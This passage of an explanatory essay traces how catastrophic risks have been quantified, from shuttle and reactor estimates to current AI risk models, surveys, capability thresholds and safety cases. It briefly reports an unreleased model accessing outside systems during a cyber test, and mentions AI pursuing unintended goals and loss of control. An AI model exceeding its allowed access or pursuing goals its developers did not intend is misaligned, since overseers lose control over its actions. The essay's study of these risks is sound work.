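Every estimate after Challenger was within a factor of about four of the programme's actual loss rate, while the 1985 figure was wrong by a factor of more than 1,000. Joe Sutter, a former head of design at Boeing who served on the Rogers Commission, explained in the Los Angeles Times' *Although Safer, Space Shuttle Is Still a Risky Ride* (1996) why the shuttle was never going to be as safe as an airliner. An airliner has backups for virtually every part, but the failure of any one of several hundred parts could destroy a shuttle.

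Hamlin and colleagues wrote that their figure of one in 85 agreed well with the record, which was then two losses in 129 flights, or one in 65. This agreement is limited evidence of the model's accuracy, because the analysts had built in what they learned from both accidents, so the model should come close to the past loss rate. Later flights would test its accuracy, but NASA made only six more before it retired the shuttle.

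NASA officials still disagreed about launches after they had better risk estimates. In June 2006, CBS News reported that NASA's safety director and its chief engineer had both opposed launching Discovery until engineers fixed a remaining problem with foam. The official odds of disaster were one in 100. The Administrator, Michael Griffin, decided the launch was worth the added risk, and the crew came home safely. Unlike the officials above Stanley Reinartz in 1986, Griffin knew about the objections when he decided.

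### Looking back at the first flights

Near the end of the programme, NASA's analysts used their latest model to estimate the risk on earlier flights. They altered the model to match the shuttle's design at each stage but kept what they had learned since. Pearlman (2011), in *First shuttle flights had 1 in 9 chance of tragedy*, quotes the results from *Florida Today*. The estimated risk was one in nine on each of the first nine flights and one in 10 on each of the next 16, including Challenger's last. By 2011 it had fallen to one in 90. A version that Benjamin and colleagues reproduce gives one in 12 for the first flight.

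These estimates are about ten times as high as the engineers' figure. If they are right, NASA should have expected to lose two or three shuttles in the first 25 flights. It had about a 25% chance of losing no more than one, so its single loss would have been only moderately lucky.

*Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) found that the risk hardly fell over the first 25 flights because NASA had not dealt with its main causes. It then fell in steps, mostly after the two accidents. Redesigning the shuttle after Challenger cut the risk by about 40%, according to Benjamin and colleagues, and the changes after Columbia cut it by about 35%. A safe flight did little to reduce the risk of the next one unless engineers learned from it and changed the shuttle. Hamlin also found that the risk could rise when managers gave up safety margin for better performance, or when something outside the programme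 forced a change, as the rule on Freon did.

The estimates for the early flights could be too low or too high. The analysts knew about the two hazards that had destroyed shuttles, but they could have missed others that never caused an accident. They also had to judge how likely each accident had been, and people tend to overestimate the probability of something they know happened.

John Shannon, who managed the shuttle programme, told Florida Today that NASA now understood the real risk, "but there was no way to know at the time". He was largely right about the foam, since nobody in 1981 had calculated what a piece of it could do to a wing. But analysts had estimated before the Challenger accident that the boosters would fail about once in 100 uses, and inspectors kept finding damaged seals.

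Benjamin and colleagues estimated what a detailed PRA would have shown before Challenger's last flight by removing from the model what NASA had learned from the two accidents. The actual risk was about five times what that PRA would have given, which implies a PRA estimate of about one in 50. By comparison, the managers' figure was 10,000 times too low.

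## Why are estimates of rare failures stated too confidently?

Even a detailed probabilistic risk assessment before Challenger's last flight would probably have put the risk too low, and Rasmussen's team, though careful, published an error band that was too narrow. There are four main explanations for such overconfidence, which apply to the reactor study and the shuttle to different degrees. An analyst's argument may contain a mistake, experts may be too sure of the numbers they supply, the analysis may leave out accidents or links between failures, and the organisation that pays for the estimate may have reasons to play down doubts.

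### The chance that the argument is wrong

Suppose a report puts the probability of a disaster at one in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that this is the probability only if the report's argument is sound. A reader who wants the probability of the disaster itself must also allow for a flaw in the argument. If X means that the disaster happens and A means that the argument is sound, then:

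P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

The vertical bar means "given that". As an example, take a calculation that gives one in 100,000. A reader thinks there is a 1% chance that the calculation is unsound, and that the risk would be one in 100 if so:

P(X) = 0.00001 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 0.00011

The total is about 11 in 100,000, and the calculated risk accounts for only 1 of those 11. Halving the calculated risk through better engineering would therefore lower the total by about 5%, while halving the chance of a flaw through review would lower it by almost half.

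Ord and colleagues argue that doubt about an argument should raise an extremely low risk estimate, because almost any other value is higher. This is their reply to the objection that doubt could lower an estimate as easily as raise it. They accept that the effect reverses for very high estimates. For example, the engineers who gave the moon landings less than a 5% chance of success should have become more hopeful if they had doubted their own method.

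It is hard to estimate how often arguments are unsound. Ord and colleagues start with biomedical papers. Journals retract about six in 100,000 of these, but one statistical model suggests that they would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Ord and colleagues treat this estimate as a minimum because many serious errors never lead to a retraction. Biomedical papers are an imperfect guide to engineering studies, but it would be surprising if engineers were thousands of times more reliable.

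One example is a safety analysis for a particle collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory. Physicists had calculated that the risk of the collider creating a form of matter that would consume the Earth was below two in a billion per year. If each of the calculation's approximately 30 steps had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of a flaw somewhere was about 0.3%, more than a million times the calculated risk.

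The argument did have a flaw. It relied partly on the fact that planets and stars had survived natural collisions of the same kind. In 2005, when the collider had already been running for five years, Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out that the Earth's survival is weaker evidence than it seems, because if the Earth had been destroyed, nobody would be alive to notice. But their corrected estimate was even lower, below one in a trillion per year, so a flaw in a safety argument does not necessarily mean that the machine is dangerous. The probability of disaster if the argument is wrong is the hardest number in the formula to estimate, and Ord and colleagues say they have little idea what it should be for colliders.

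The formula can also be applied to the reactor and shuttle figures. The values in the two middle columns are illustrations.

| Estimate | Stated probability | Chance the argument is unsound | Probability if it is | Combined probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WASH-1400, core melt | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 6,700 |
| WASH-1400, worst accident | 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
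| NASA managers, loss of a shuttle | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 50 | 1 in 500 |

A core-melt rate of one in 100 is about the highest that was consistent with the operating record by 1978. If the rate were one in 1,000 instead, the combined figure would be one in 17,000, close to Rasmussen's. The estimate for the worst accident is much more sensitive to the assumed rate. One in 1,000 is probably too high for an accident that kills thousands of people, but even one in 100,000 would make the combined probability 11 times the stated one.

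NASA's figure had no calculation behind it, so there was no argument to check. Someone with no reason to trust it should have used the failure rate of other rockets, about one in 50. Even someone 90% sure that NASA's judgement was right should have put the risk near one in 500.

### Ranges that are too narrow

The formula shows why readers should distrust very small probabilities, but not why experts state them so confidently. Psychologists study this confidence by asking people for ranges that should contain the true value, say, 98% of the time, and counting how often they do.

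Henrion and Fischhoff (1986), in *Assessing uncertainty in physical constants*, compared old measurements of quantities such as the speed of light with later, better ones, and found that physicists had consistently understated their errors. Among 306 estimates of the properties of particles, 7% of the true values lay outside the 98% range, when only 2% should have. In seven other sets of measurements, the share outside ranged from 7% to 57%, with a median of 14%.

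Most people judge their uncertainty less accurately than physicists, who can repeat their measurements. In experiments with specialists and the public, between 20% and 45% of true values typically fall outside people's 98% ranges, when only 2% should. In a 1976 study by Hynes and Vanmarcke, seven leading geotechnical engineers predicted how high an embankment could be built before the clay under it failed. Each gave a range that should have had a 50% chance of containing the answer, but none of the seven ranges did.

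People are overconfident even when nobody asks them for a range, so difficulty expressing ranges probably isn't the whole explanation. *A Behavioral Demonstration of Overconfidence in Judgment* tested this by penalizing guesses that were too high more than guesses that were too low, or the reverse. Someone unsure of the answer should shift their guess a long way in the direction with the smaller penalty. Participants shifted less than their actual knowledge justified.

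Overconfidence of this size could explain much of what was wrong with WASH-1400's error band. In the physics data, the median miss rate for 98% ranges was 14%, and a range that misses that often needs to be about 1.6 times as wide. On a log-normal curve, that changes Rasmussen's factor of five to about 13, and the range for core melts becomes one in 250,000 to one in 1,600 reactor-years. The rate of one in 4,000 that the world's reactors later suffered, counting every melted reactor, would be well inside it. This calculation is rough because a band for a whole reactor combines many separate judgements. Individual errors partly cancel out when analysts combine them, but overconfidence about every input does not.

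It explains much less about the shuttle. In these experiments people's ranges are typically a few times too narrow, while NASA's managers gave no range, and their estimate was wrong by a factor of more than 1,000.

### Missing accidents and shared causes

Mistakes in a risk assessment's input numbers can make its estimate too high or too low. Omitting a possible accident can only make the estimate too low, because it is a sum of probabilities and none of them is negative. Treating linked failures as independent also usually lowers the estimate, as it did for the imaginary plant with two pumps and one power supply.

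The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that complex systems have so many possible accidents that a very unlikely one will happen from time to time. If analysts left out a million accident sequences, each with a probability of one in a billion per year, their combined probability would be one in 1,000 per year. That is 20 times Rasmussen's estimate for all core melts, yet no reviewer would think any one of the missing sequences likely enough to include.

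Even experts who understand the science and know the stakes are high leave things out of their models. Ord and colleagues give the example of Castle Bravo, an American nuclear test in 1954. Its designers expected an explosion equivalent to four to eight million tons of TNT, but the yield was 15 million. Their model neglected the reactions of one form of lithium, which turned out to supply most of the energy. Radioactive fallout reached parts of the Marshall Islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and killed one of the boat's crew.

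In WASH-1400, omissions probably mattered at least as much as overconfidence. Rasmussen's team missed pump seal failures, did not model operators turning off cooling that worked, and dismissed earthquakes on weak evidence. But most later accidents in light-water reactors went through stages the team had described, such as a small leak or a complete loss of power. The team mainly missed things that started an accident or made it worse, which is some reason to doubt that a million unknown sequences dominate the risk.

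The kinds of failure NASA left out explain only a small part of its error. If each had the same one in 100,000 probability as the one failure NASA considered, the total would be only about one in 7,000, so most of the error was in the estimate for that one failure.

### Who wants the number, and who can check it

An organisation can make an estimate look more certain than the people who calculated it believe it is. In *Disowning Fukushima*, a study of how officials defended risk assessments after the 2011 disaster, the sociologist Downer (2013) argues that this happens routinely with nuclear power. Engineers discuss the limits of their calculations among themselves, but politicians and the public mostly hear the result. At a joint meeting of NASA and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) in 2010, participants stressed that all models are wrong but some are useful. The meeting's summary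 also warned that "overly detailed models may erode decisionmaker confidence". NRC guidelines from 2004 advised staff not to say "I cannot guarantee" to the public.

The effect is clearest in very low estimates. The French manufacturer Areva told a British regulator that its new reactor would suffer core damage once in 1.6 million years, and called the probability of a core melt "infinitesimal". Before Fukushima, people often quoted a rate of one severe accident per 100,000 reactor-years for existing plants. The actual worldwide rate, counting every reactor that melted, is about 25 times higher.

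Downer also asks why such accidents have done so little to reduce trust in the estimates. He found four defences of them after Fukushima:

- Some experts denied that the assessment had failed, because the tsunami was larger than the plant was designed to survive. Downer replies that deciding how large a tsunami to plan for was part of the assessment.
- Others said that Fukushima was a special case, an old plant under weak Japanese regulation. But an American company had designed its reactors, and 23 of the same type were running in the United States.
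- Many blamed people who had broken the rules. Downer thinks an assessment should allow for this, since people in every organisation sometimes break rules.
- Regulators promised to correct the mistakes. Correcting known mistakes does not show how many unknown ones remain.

Downer accepts that each defence is partly true. Regulators should not abandon a method after one failure, and a Japanese sea wall does reveal little about a plant in Illinois. But he objects that people can use these defences after any accident, so no accident would ever count against the method.

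He writes as if engineers' error margins would turn one in ten million into one in nine million at worst, but WASH-1400's error bands were a factor of five in each direction, and later studies used wider ones. He also treats the "Rasmussen report" as a 1967 forerunner of WASH-1400, when they are the same study. Neither mistake affects his main argument about how officials present the numbers.

Both earlier cases fit that argument, in different ways. The Atomic Energy Commission hoped for a reassuring result, and WASH-1400's Executive Summary left out much of the uncertainty. Yet the team published its methods in enough detail for the Lewis Committee to find the flaw in its square-root bounding model. NASA published no calculation for its estimate of one in 100,000, so outsiders could only compare it with the record of other rockets. For NASA, this institutional explanation is the strongest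 of the four, because its managers had a figure that suited the programme and no procedure required them to defend it.

People can state overconfident estimates without lying. Ord and colleagues describe expectation bias, in which people steer a model towards the answer they expect or want, and it affects protesters as well as promoters. In Vaughan's account of the normalisation of deviance at NASA, people also believed what they said. In another paper on Fukushima, Downer advises critics to temper accusations of deception because complex technical claims can be honestly ambiguous.

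### The case for doing the calculation anyway

Defenders of PRA think critics pay too much attention to the final number. In 1981 Stanley Kaplan and John Garrick, two American risk analysts, defined risk as the answers to three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what are the consequences? The answers form a list of accidents, each with a probability and an amount of harm, together with the analyst's uncertainty about them. Kaplan and Garrick thought a single number was not enough to describe a risk.

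George Apostolakis, an MIT professor who served on the NRC's reactor safety advisory committee, built on this in *How Useful is Quantitative Risk Assessment?* (2003), which argues that the method's main value is in finding weak points. Before the PRA of the shuttle's power units, engineers had identified 313 ways the units could fail and put 106 on the critical items list. The PRA found that 20 of these failures accounted for 99% of the risk of losing a shuttle or its crew through the power units, and two of those 20 were not on the critical items list.

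Another of his examples is an incinerator for chemical weapons at Tooele, Utah, which analysts studied during its construction. They found that the main danger to workers was vapour building up and igniting in an airlock leading to a furnace. Engineers added a vent and limited how long anything could stay in the airlock. The finding was useful even if the calculated probability was wrong by a factor of ten.

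Apostolakis also argues that refusing to calculate does not remove the uncertainty. Regulators who judge a plant to pose no "undue risk" are making an unstated judgement about probability. Writing the numbers down lets other experts see the assumptions and argue about them. He says experienced analysts become more suspicious as the reported probabilities get lower.

He wants decisions to be "risk-informed" rather than "risk-based", with the estimate as only one input, as in the NRC's rules for licence changes. By his own account the total is incomplete, because the method handles some things badly or not at all, including operators who make an accident worse, software errors, a poor safety culture, and mistakes in design and manufacturing.

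His reply on the shuttle is less convincing. He says the errors in NASA's early figures matter little because NASA did "very little, if anything" with them. But senior NASA people reportedly cited the one in 100,000 estimate when arguing against fitting explosive charges. A bad estimate can influence a decision even when no formal rule gives it a role.

Apostolakis and Downer disagree less than they seem to, because Apostolakis describes how a careful regulator should use a PRA, while Downer describes what happens once its overall risk estimate reaches politicians and the public. The same PRA can help engineers find a bad valve and also lead a government to believe it needs no evacuation plan.

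### What helps, and how much

The simplest remedy is to train experts. In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) analysed more than 60,000 judgements by about 2,000 national security officials from NATO countries and their partners. The officials were overwhelmingly overconfident, but two minutes of training significantly improved their performance. This is good evidence that people can learn to express more doubt. However, Friedman could check these judgements against known answers, which nobody can do for estimates of a disaster that has not happened.

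It may also help to change how analysts ask for estimates. A reader commenting on the statistics blog post *An idea for getting approximately calibrated 50% subjective probability ranges* (2025) summarized the research as showing that no mathematical correction works consistently, but some psychological techniques might help a lot. This source is informal, but the claim fits the history of WASH-1400, where a formula could not replace knowledge about how control rods fail.

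Structured expert elicitation combines several of these ideas. The NRC's analysts used a form of it for NUREG-1150, interviewing specialists separately and giving each equal weight. Roger Cooke, a mathematician who worked at Delft University of Technology, proposed weighting experts by how well they do on calibration questions, whose answers the analyst knows but the experts do not.

Suppose an expert answers ten calibration questions with 90% ranges. If the expert is well calibrated, the chance that five or fewer ranges contain the true value is only about one in 600, so that result would be strong evidence of overconfidence. Seven or fewer would happen about 7% of the time, which is much weaker evidence. Researchers have tested Cooke's method by weighting experts according to their performance on some of the questions and then using the weighted panel to predict the answers to the others.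 These panels have mostly done better than equally weighted ones, though critics dispute by how much. The method still depends on experts being as reliable about rare disasters as they are about the calibration questions.

Independent arguments can reduce the chance of an undetected flaw. Ord and colleagues praise a study of whether the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva could make a dangerous black hole. The study first argues that any such black hole would evaporate. If it did not, the study argues, it could not lose its electric charge either, and charged black holes made by cosmic rays would already have harmed the Earth. If that argument also failed, the survival of dense stars showed that black holes would grow too slowly to matter. If each argument has a 1% chance of being wrong and they are independent, the chance that all three are wrong is one in a million.

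But arguments, like pumps, can fail from a common cause. If there is a one in 1,000 chance that a shared assumption in physics is wrong and undermines all three, that chance makes up most of the total. Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote the study, mentioned probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). No set of arguments is reliable enough to support a number that small.

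The evidence for independent review comes mostly from individual cases. Lewis and colleagues thought that only deep and systematic peer review could give confidence in a study as large as WASH-1400, and judged the review it had received inadequate. Their own review found errors the study's team had missed. Reviews of the first draft of NUREG-1150 led its analysts to redo the work. But the collider's flaw went unnoticed for five years, and nobody knows how many errors reviewers miss. Ord and colleagues suggest making some people responsible for finding errors by dividing the work between a "blue team" that estimates the risk and a "red team" that tries to show the danger is real.

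They also recommend checking a model's predictions about smaller, more common accidents. Of these remedies, only this one tests the model against events, and analysts can use precursors to do this before a disaster. When the evidence supports only an upper and a lower bound, analysts can at least report both. They can compare the upper bound with the operating record, but they usually cannot use the record to test the lower one.

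### Can some risks not be quantified at all?

Downer argues that a one-in-a-million estimate of the chance of a meltdown is useless if there is also an unknowable chance that the estimate is completely wrong. Ord and colleagues would put a rough number on the chance of such an error, which is better than ignoring it. If the estimate of the total risk then depends almost entirely on that rough number, the detailed calculation has added little to it.

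Some small probabilities can be known. Lottery operators can calculate odds of far less than one in a million because they know exactly how the draw works. In *The Aviation Paradox*, Downer (2016) asks why people can know the reliability of jetliners but not of reactors. In his earlier paper, he credited jetliners' reliability to billions of flights, thousands of accidents, and manufacturers' restraint about changing designs. Reactors have had far less operating experience, and the public would not accept thousands of accidents to gain more.

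Some risks, such as the sabotage that Rasmussen's team left out of its total, also depend on people's decisions. Derbyshire and colleagues argue in *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises* (2025) that risk assessments should go beyond probability and lead people to expect surprises. An operator can prepare for a loss of all power without knowing how likely each cause is.

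It is much easier to show that a complex new system is dangerous than to show that it is extremely safe. The failures of earlier rockets were enough to suggest that the shuttle's boosters were dangerous, but no evidence available in 1985 could have justified a failure probability of one in 100,000. Refusing to estimate the risk did not keep NASA from overstating the shuttle's safety, because its managers ended up quoting a number anyway.

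## How are catastrophic AI risks being quantified now?

People now quote probabilities for AI disasters without any past cases to count, as NASA's managers did for the shuttle. Some analysts are adapting probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) to AI. Others calculate how much damage criminals could do with an AI system, or ask experts how likely a catastrophe is. Most large developers instead test whether a model has a dangerous ability and act on the result without estimating a probability.

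### Risk assessment without components

A fault tree traces an accident back to parts that have failure records. Engineers can split a power grid into generators, transformers and breakers and combine their failure rates, but Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* that nobody can yet split a large neural network this way. Developers also keep changing their systems through further training, so a measured failure rate may be wrong within months. An AI system can also fail in new ways, for example by achieving its goal by a route its designers did not foresee. Wisakanto and colleagues compare assessing such a system to modelling a control system whose logic might rewrite itself while running.

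The method keeps the systematic search of a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) but does not rely on precise failure rates. Assessors go through the "aspects" of an AI system, which include its capabilities, its knowledge of particular fields, its affordances (what it can reach and use, such as software tools) and the areas of life it can affect. They consider what harm could follow if the system is good or bad at something. For example, if an AI system that orders drugs for a hospital is skilled with software, an intruder could use it to attack the hospital's network, and if it is bad at arithmetic, it could order the wrong dose.

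The assessors trace each path forward from the aspect to the harm, much as in an event tree, and backward from the harm, as in a fault tree. They then put the likelihood and severity into broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, and record their evidence and assumptions. A workbook combines the results into a report card.

The bands account for uncertainty about the paths the assessors found, but not about the paths they missed. If ten separate paths lead to the same disaster and each has a probability between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 a year, the total is between one in 1,000 and one in 100. Assessors who found only three of the paths would report a total between about one in 3,300 and one in 330, so the true value could be above their whole range.

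Analysts have to look for many possible paths to an AI disaster. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) cites a review that collected 1,725 documented AI risks and sorted most of them into 24 groups.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop of 22 experts, calls Wisakanto's method "robust and defensible". However, Wisakanto co-wrote the paper, which also lists the validation of AI risk models as an open problem.

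### From a benchmark score to a dollar figure

The damage from one kind of crime is easier to estimate. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) modelled nine types of cyberattack in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, a study led by the non-profit SaferAI. They estimated the yearly damage from each type, with and without AI, by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from each success.

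The worked example is ransomware, software that encrypts a victim's files so that attackers can demand payment to unlock them. A gang of about ten people uses an unpatched flaw to get into the network of a company with 75 to 250 employees, copies the files and then encrypts them.

To count the gangs, the analysts started with about 700 "affiliates", criminals who rent ransomware from its makers. They assumed that about 200 of these were gangs of ten and that 40% of the gangs attacked companies of this size, leaving 80. Of those, 40% both copied and encrypted files, leaving 32, and 29% of the 32 got in through software flaws, leaving about ten.

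The analysts made three estimates of how often a gang attacks. Its working hours would allow about 150 attempts a year, past successes suggested 350, and the payouts needed to keep a gang together suggested 400. They settled on 200. The estimate of 350 is uncertain because it assumes that each member succeeds three or four times a year. Some of the records behind it count victims per "affiliate", which elsewhere in the model can mean a whole gang. If it means that here, the estimate falls to about 35.

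An attempt succeeds only if the gang completes every step, so the steps act like an AND gate. The analysts gave the gang a 65% chance of spreading through the network, 90% each for collecting the data and for keeping control of the planted software, and 80% for encrypting the files. Combined with the estimates for the other steps, these put the overall chance of success at 6.4%.

| Input, without AI | Low estimate (5th percentile) | Most likely | High estimate (95th percentile) |
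|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 1 | 10 | 40 |
| Attempts per gang per year | 75 | 200 | 500 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | – | 6.4% | – |
| Victim's recovery cost | $300,000 | $650,000 | $1.5 million |
| Average ransom, counting victims who refuse to pay | $50,000 | $165,000 | $400,000 |

Multiplying the most likely values gives damage of about $102 million a year, of which about $20 million is ransom collected by 100 criminals. The analysts checked the ransom figure against outside data. At that rate, the roughly 3,000 people in the business would collect $600 million a year. A company that traces cryptocurrency payments put actual ransom payments in 2024 at $813 million. The check is encouraging, but it covers only a fifth of the estimated damage.

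Murray and colleagues then estimated how AI would change each input, using two benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). Cybench has 40 puzzles from hacking contests, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws that companies had paid outsiders to find. Nine cybersecurity experts considered an attacker whose AI could solve tasks up to a given difficulty. For each input, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence in that range. They revised their answers after discussing them.

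This one scenario required 50 estimates from each expert. To cover all nine scenarios, the analysts had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five invented specialists. They then drew 100,000 samples from the simulated specialists' ranges, using the Monte Carlo method as Rasmussen's team had.

With the best AI available in October 2025, the estimated damage from this kind of ransomware was between $8.8 million and $1.75 billion a year, with a most likely value of $103 million. With AI that could solve every task in both benchmarks, the range was $30 million to $2.9 billion, with a most likely value of $196 million.

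Murray and colleagues compared means and found that current AI raised the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios. The similarity between the $103 million figure and the $102 million baseline is not evidence that AI made no difference, because the two were calculated differently. The baseline is the product of most likely values, while $103 million is the peak of a skewed distribution whose mean is much higher.

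In the other two, spying by governments and ransomware attacks on large companies, AI seemed to lower the risk. The simulated specialists reasoned that AI tools might hinder skilled attackers. They also gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline's, which lowers the mean for the same reason that Rasmussen's narrow error band did.

The simulated specialists' probability estimates were within 6% of the humans' on average, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. These differences compounded, so the human panel's estimate of the increase in total damage was sometimes more than ten times higher. Some of the human judgements were also odd. One expert gave a value three times lower than the baseline, apparently ignoring it, and another gave the same answer at every level of difficulty.

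The benchmarks are also a poor guide to some of the inputs. Neither tests how well an AI system can negotiate a ransom, so the analysts relied on Cybench's cryptography puzzles, though they admitted that these may have little bearing on the size of a ransom. The model also assumes that no working safeguards limit attackers' use of the AI system. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions yet. They published the numbers so that experts could see which inputs they disagreed about.

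GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* applies a similar model to worms, programs that spread from computer to computer by themselves. In a pilot survey, cybersecurity experts and successful forecasters considered what would happen if AI let a quarter of moderately skilled attackers write elite-level attack software. Under that assumption, their median estimate of the chance that a worm would cause at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 roughly tripled.

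### Forecasts of the catastrophe itself

Other researchers ask experts for the probability of a catastrophe. In late 2025 Saeri and colleagues surveyed 272 experts by the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and revise their answers. The survey covered 24 risks, and each expert estimated the harm by 2030 from those in their own field. Assuming that nobody introduced new safeguards, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. The highest figure was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities. With practical and affordable safeguards that figure fell to about 12%, but none of the 24 fell below 5%.

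Saeri and colleagues counted either more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses as a catastrophe. According to Murray and colleagues, estimates already put the yearly damage from cybercrime in the hundreds of billions of dollars, so a large rise in fraud and hacking could count as a catastrophe even if nobody died.

The percentages cannot be combined into an overall probability either, because the categories overlap. A biological weapon designed with AI, for example, could count under two of them. If the 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for an overall probability.

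Estimates are much lower under a stricter definition. In forecasting tournaments that counted only events killing at least 800 million people, estimates for 2030 ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%.

| Who answered | What they estimated | Answer | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 272 experts, late 2025 | Catastrophe by 2030 from AI's dangerous capabilities | 21.5% (mean) | 16.9% to 26.4% (95% interval for the mean) |
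| Forecasting tournaments | Event by 2030 that kills at least 800 million | 0.01% to 0.35% | – |
| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment, no date | 5% (median), 16.2% (mean) | 0% to 70% (middle 90% of answers) |
| 241 language models, November 2026 | The same as the researchers | 10% (median) | 3.5% to 15.8% (middle 90% of answers) |

The narrow interval in the first row shows only how precisely the survey measured the panel's average. Individual experts' estimates varied far more, as did those of the researchers in the third row.

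In a forecasting tournament published in 2023, experts put the chance of human extinction from AI this century at about 3%. Superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting contests, put it at roughly a tenth of that. Few newer superforecaster estimates of catastrophe exist, so it is unclear whether recent progress in AI has changed their minds.

The last row of the table comes from Kauk (2026), *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*. He gave 241 language models the question from the 2023 survey, word for word, and 88% of their answers named loss of control over AI as the most likely cause. The models' agreement is weak evidence, because they learned from much the same text, including published surveys, and 18% of their explanations referred to experts, forecasters or polls. More expensive models gave higher figures, from about 7% for the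 cheapest to 13% for the most expensive. Kauk notes that this could reflect the models' knowledge of their own abilities, but he has no evidence that it does.

The choice of average also matters. The researchers' mean was three times their median because some of them gave very high answers. *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Bates's essay for a forecasting prize, found a similar effect in estimates built from a chain of steps. Suppose a catastrophe requires two steps, and the probability of each is equally likely to be 10% or 90%. The combined probability is then 1%, 9%, 9% or 81%. The mean is 25%, but three times out of four the true value is below 10%. Bates emphasized that the risk was probably low, and gave a best estimate of 1.6%. But spending decisions depend on the mean, as they do for core melts.

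### Are these forecasts good enough for policy?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should not rely on forecasts of human extinction from AI. A probability can be based on past cases, as in insurance, or on a well-tested theory, such as the physics that predicts an asteroid's path. Human extinction caused by AI has no past cases, and no theory predicts how societies will respond to a technology that does not exist yet. They argue that the forecasts therefore rest on personal judgement, and that presenting them as numbers makes speculation look like measurement.

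Nobody can check that judgement either. By the rule of three, ruling out a 1% chance of disaster would take about 300 comparable cases without one, but there is only one human species to observe. A forecaster with an excellent record on elections may have no skill with events this rare.

The blogger titotal explains in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* why counting past deaths caused by AI would not help estimate the risk of extinction. The count would probably suggest a tiny chance, but that figure would describe today's systems, and people are worried about future ones.

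Defenders of forecasting reply that stating probabilities makes experts accountable, because everyone can see who is usually right about nearer events, such as the next advance in AI. That is a good reason to collect short-term forecasts, but it does not show that the best short-term forecasters can also estimate the risk of extinction.

A more persuasive reply concerns the policies Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, which would do good even if the risk were negligible. A government that chose only such policies would never pay for an expensive precaution against extinction, so it would be acting as though it knew the risk was tiny. Forecasts too unreliable to justify strict rules can't show that such rules are unnecessary either.

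The objection is strong against any single figure for extinction. A minister cannot use researchers' answers, which run from 0% to 70%, to decide whether to spend a million dollars or a hundred billion. The objection is weaker against a model like SaferAI's, because police and insurers will count next year's ransomware attacks, and analysts can correct the model's inputs. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2026) recommends tools for describing uncertainty without a probability.

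### Thresholds, ratings and safety cases

AI developers mostly use capability thresholds. A company decides in advance which abilities would be dangerous, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon, and which safeguards it must have in place once a model has those abilities. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, introduced the idea in 2023, and twelve developers had adopted such policies by the time it published *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

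A threshold has an advantage over a forecast because a company can test for a dangerous ability before anyone is hurt. But Murray and colleagues object that developers who never estimate the risk cannot tell how much their safeguards reduce it, or whether those safeguards are enough. A dangerous ability can also be used for protection. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report by the industry body Frontier Model Forum, notes that an AI system that finds a software flaw can help an attacker exploit it or a defender repair it.

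Thresholds can still affect what companies do. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its safety rules and had paused its largest planned training run while it strengthened its safeguards. An unreleased model had accessed outside systems during a cyber test.

Some developers also rate risks in words. In its 2026 system cards, the reports it publishes about new models, Anthropic has described the risk from misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend, as "low" or "very low". Readers can't tell whether "very low" means one in 100 or one in a million, or whether the risk rose between two models with the same rating. NASA's table gave "remote" a number, though nobody had evidence for that number. When there is little evidence, using a word may be more honest than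 giving a figure, but the developer should state what evidence would change its rating.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used such arguments.

Suppose a developer argues that its model cannot help an amateur make a biological weapon. It might support this with three claims: the model failed the relevant tests, the testers tried hard enough to bring out its abilities, and nobody could later retrain it to do better. If a reviewer is 95% sure of each claim and the claims are independent, the reviewer can be only about 86% sure that the whole argument holds. The reviewer would need Ord and colleagues' formula to turn that confidence into a probability of disaster.

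### What the rules require

Under the European Union's AI Act, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must assess "systemic" risks, and they can follow a code of practice to show that they comply. Developers who follow the code commit to modelling how such harms could happen and estimating the risk with "state of the art" methods. Jackson and colleagues point out that the code does not define "state of the art" and that experts disagree on what it is.

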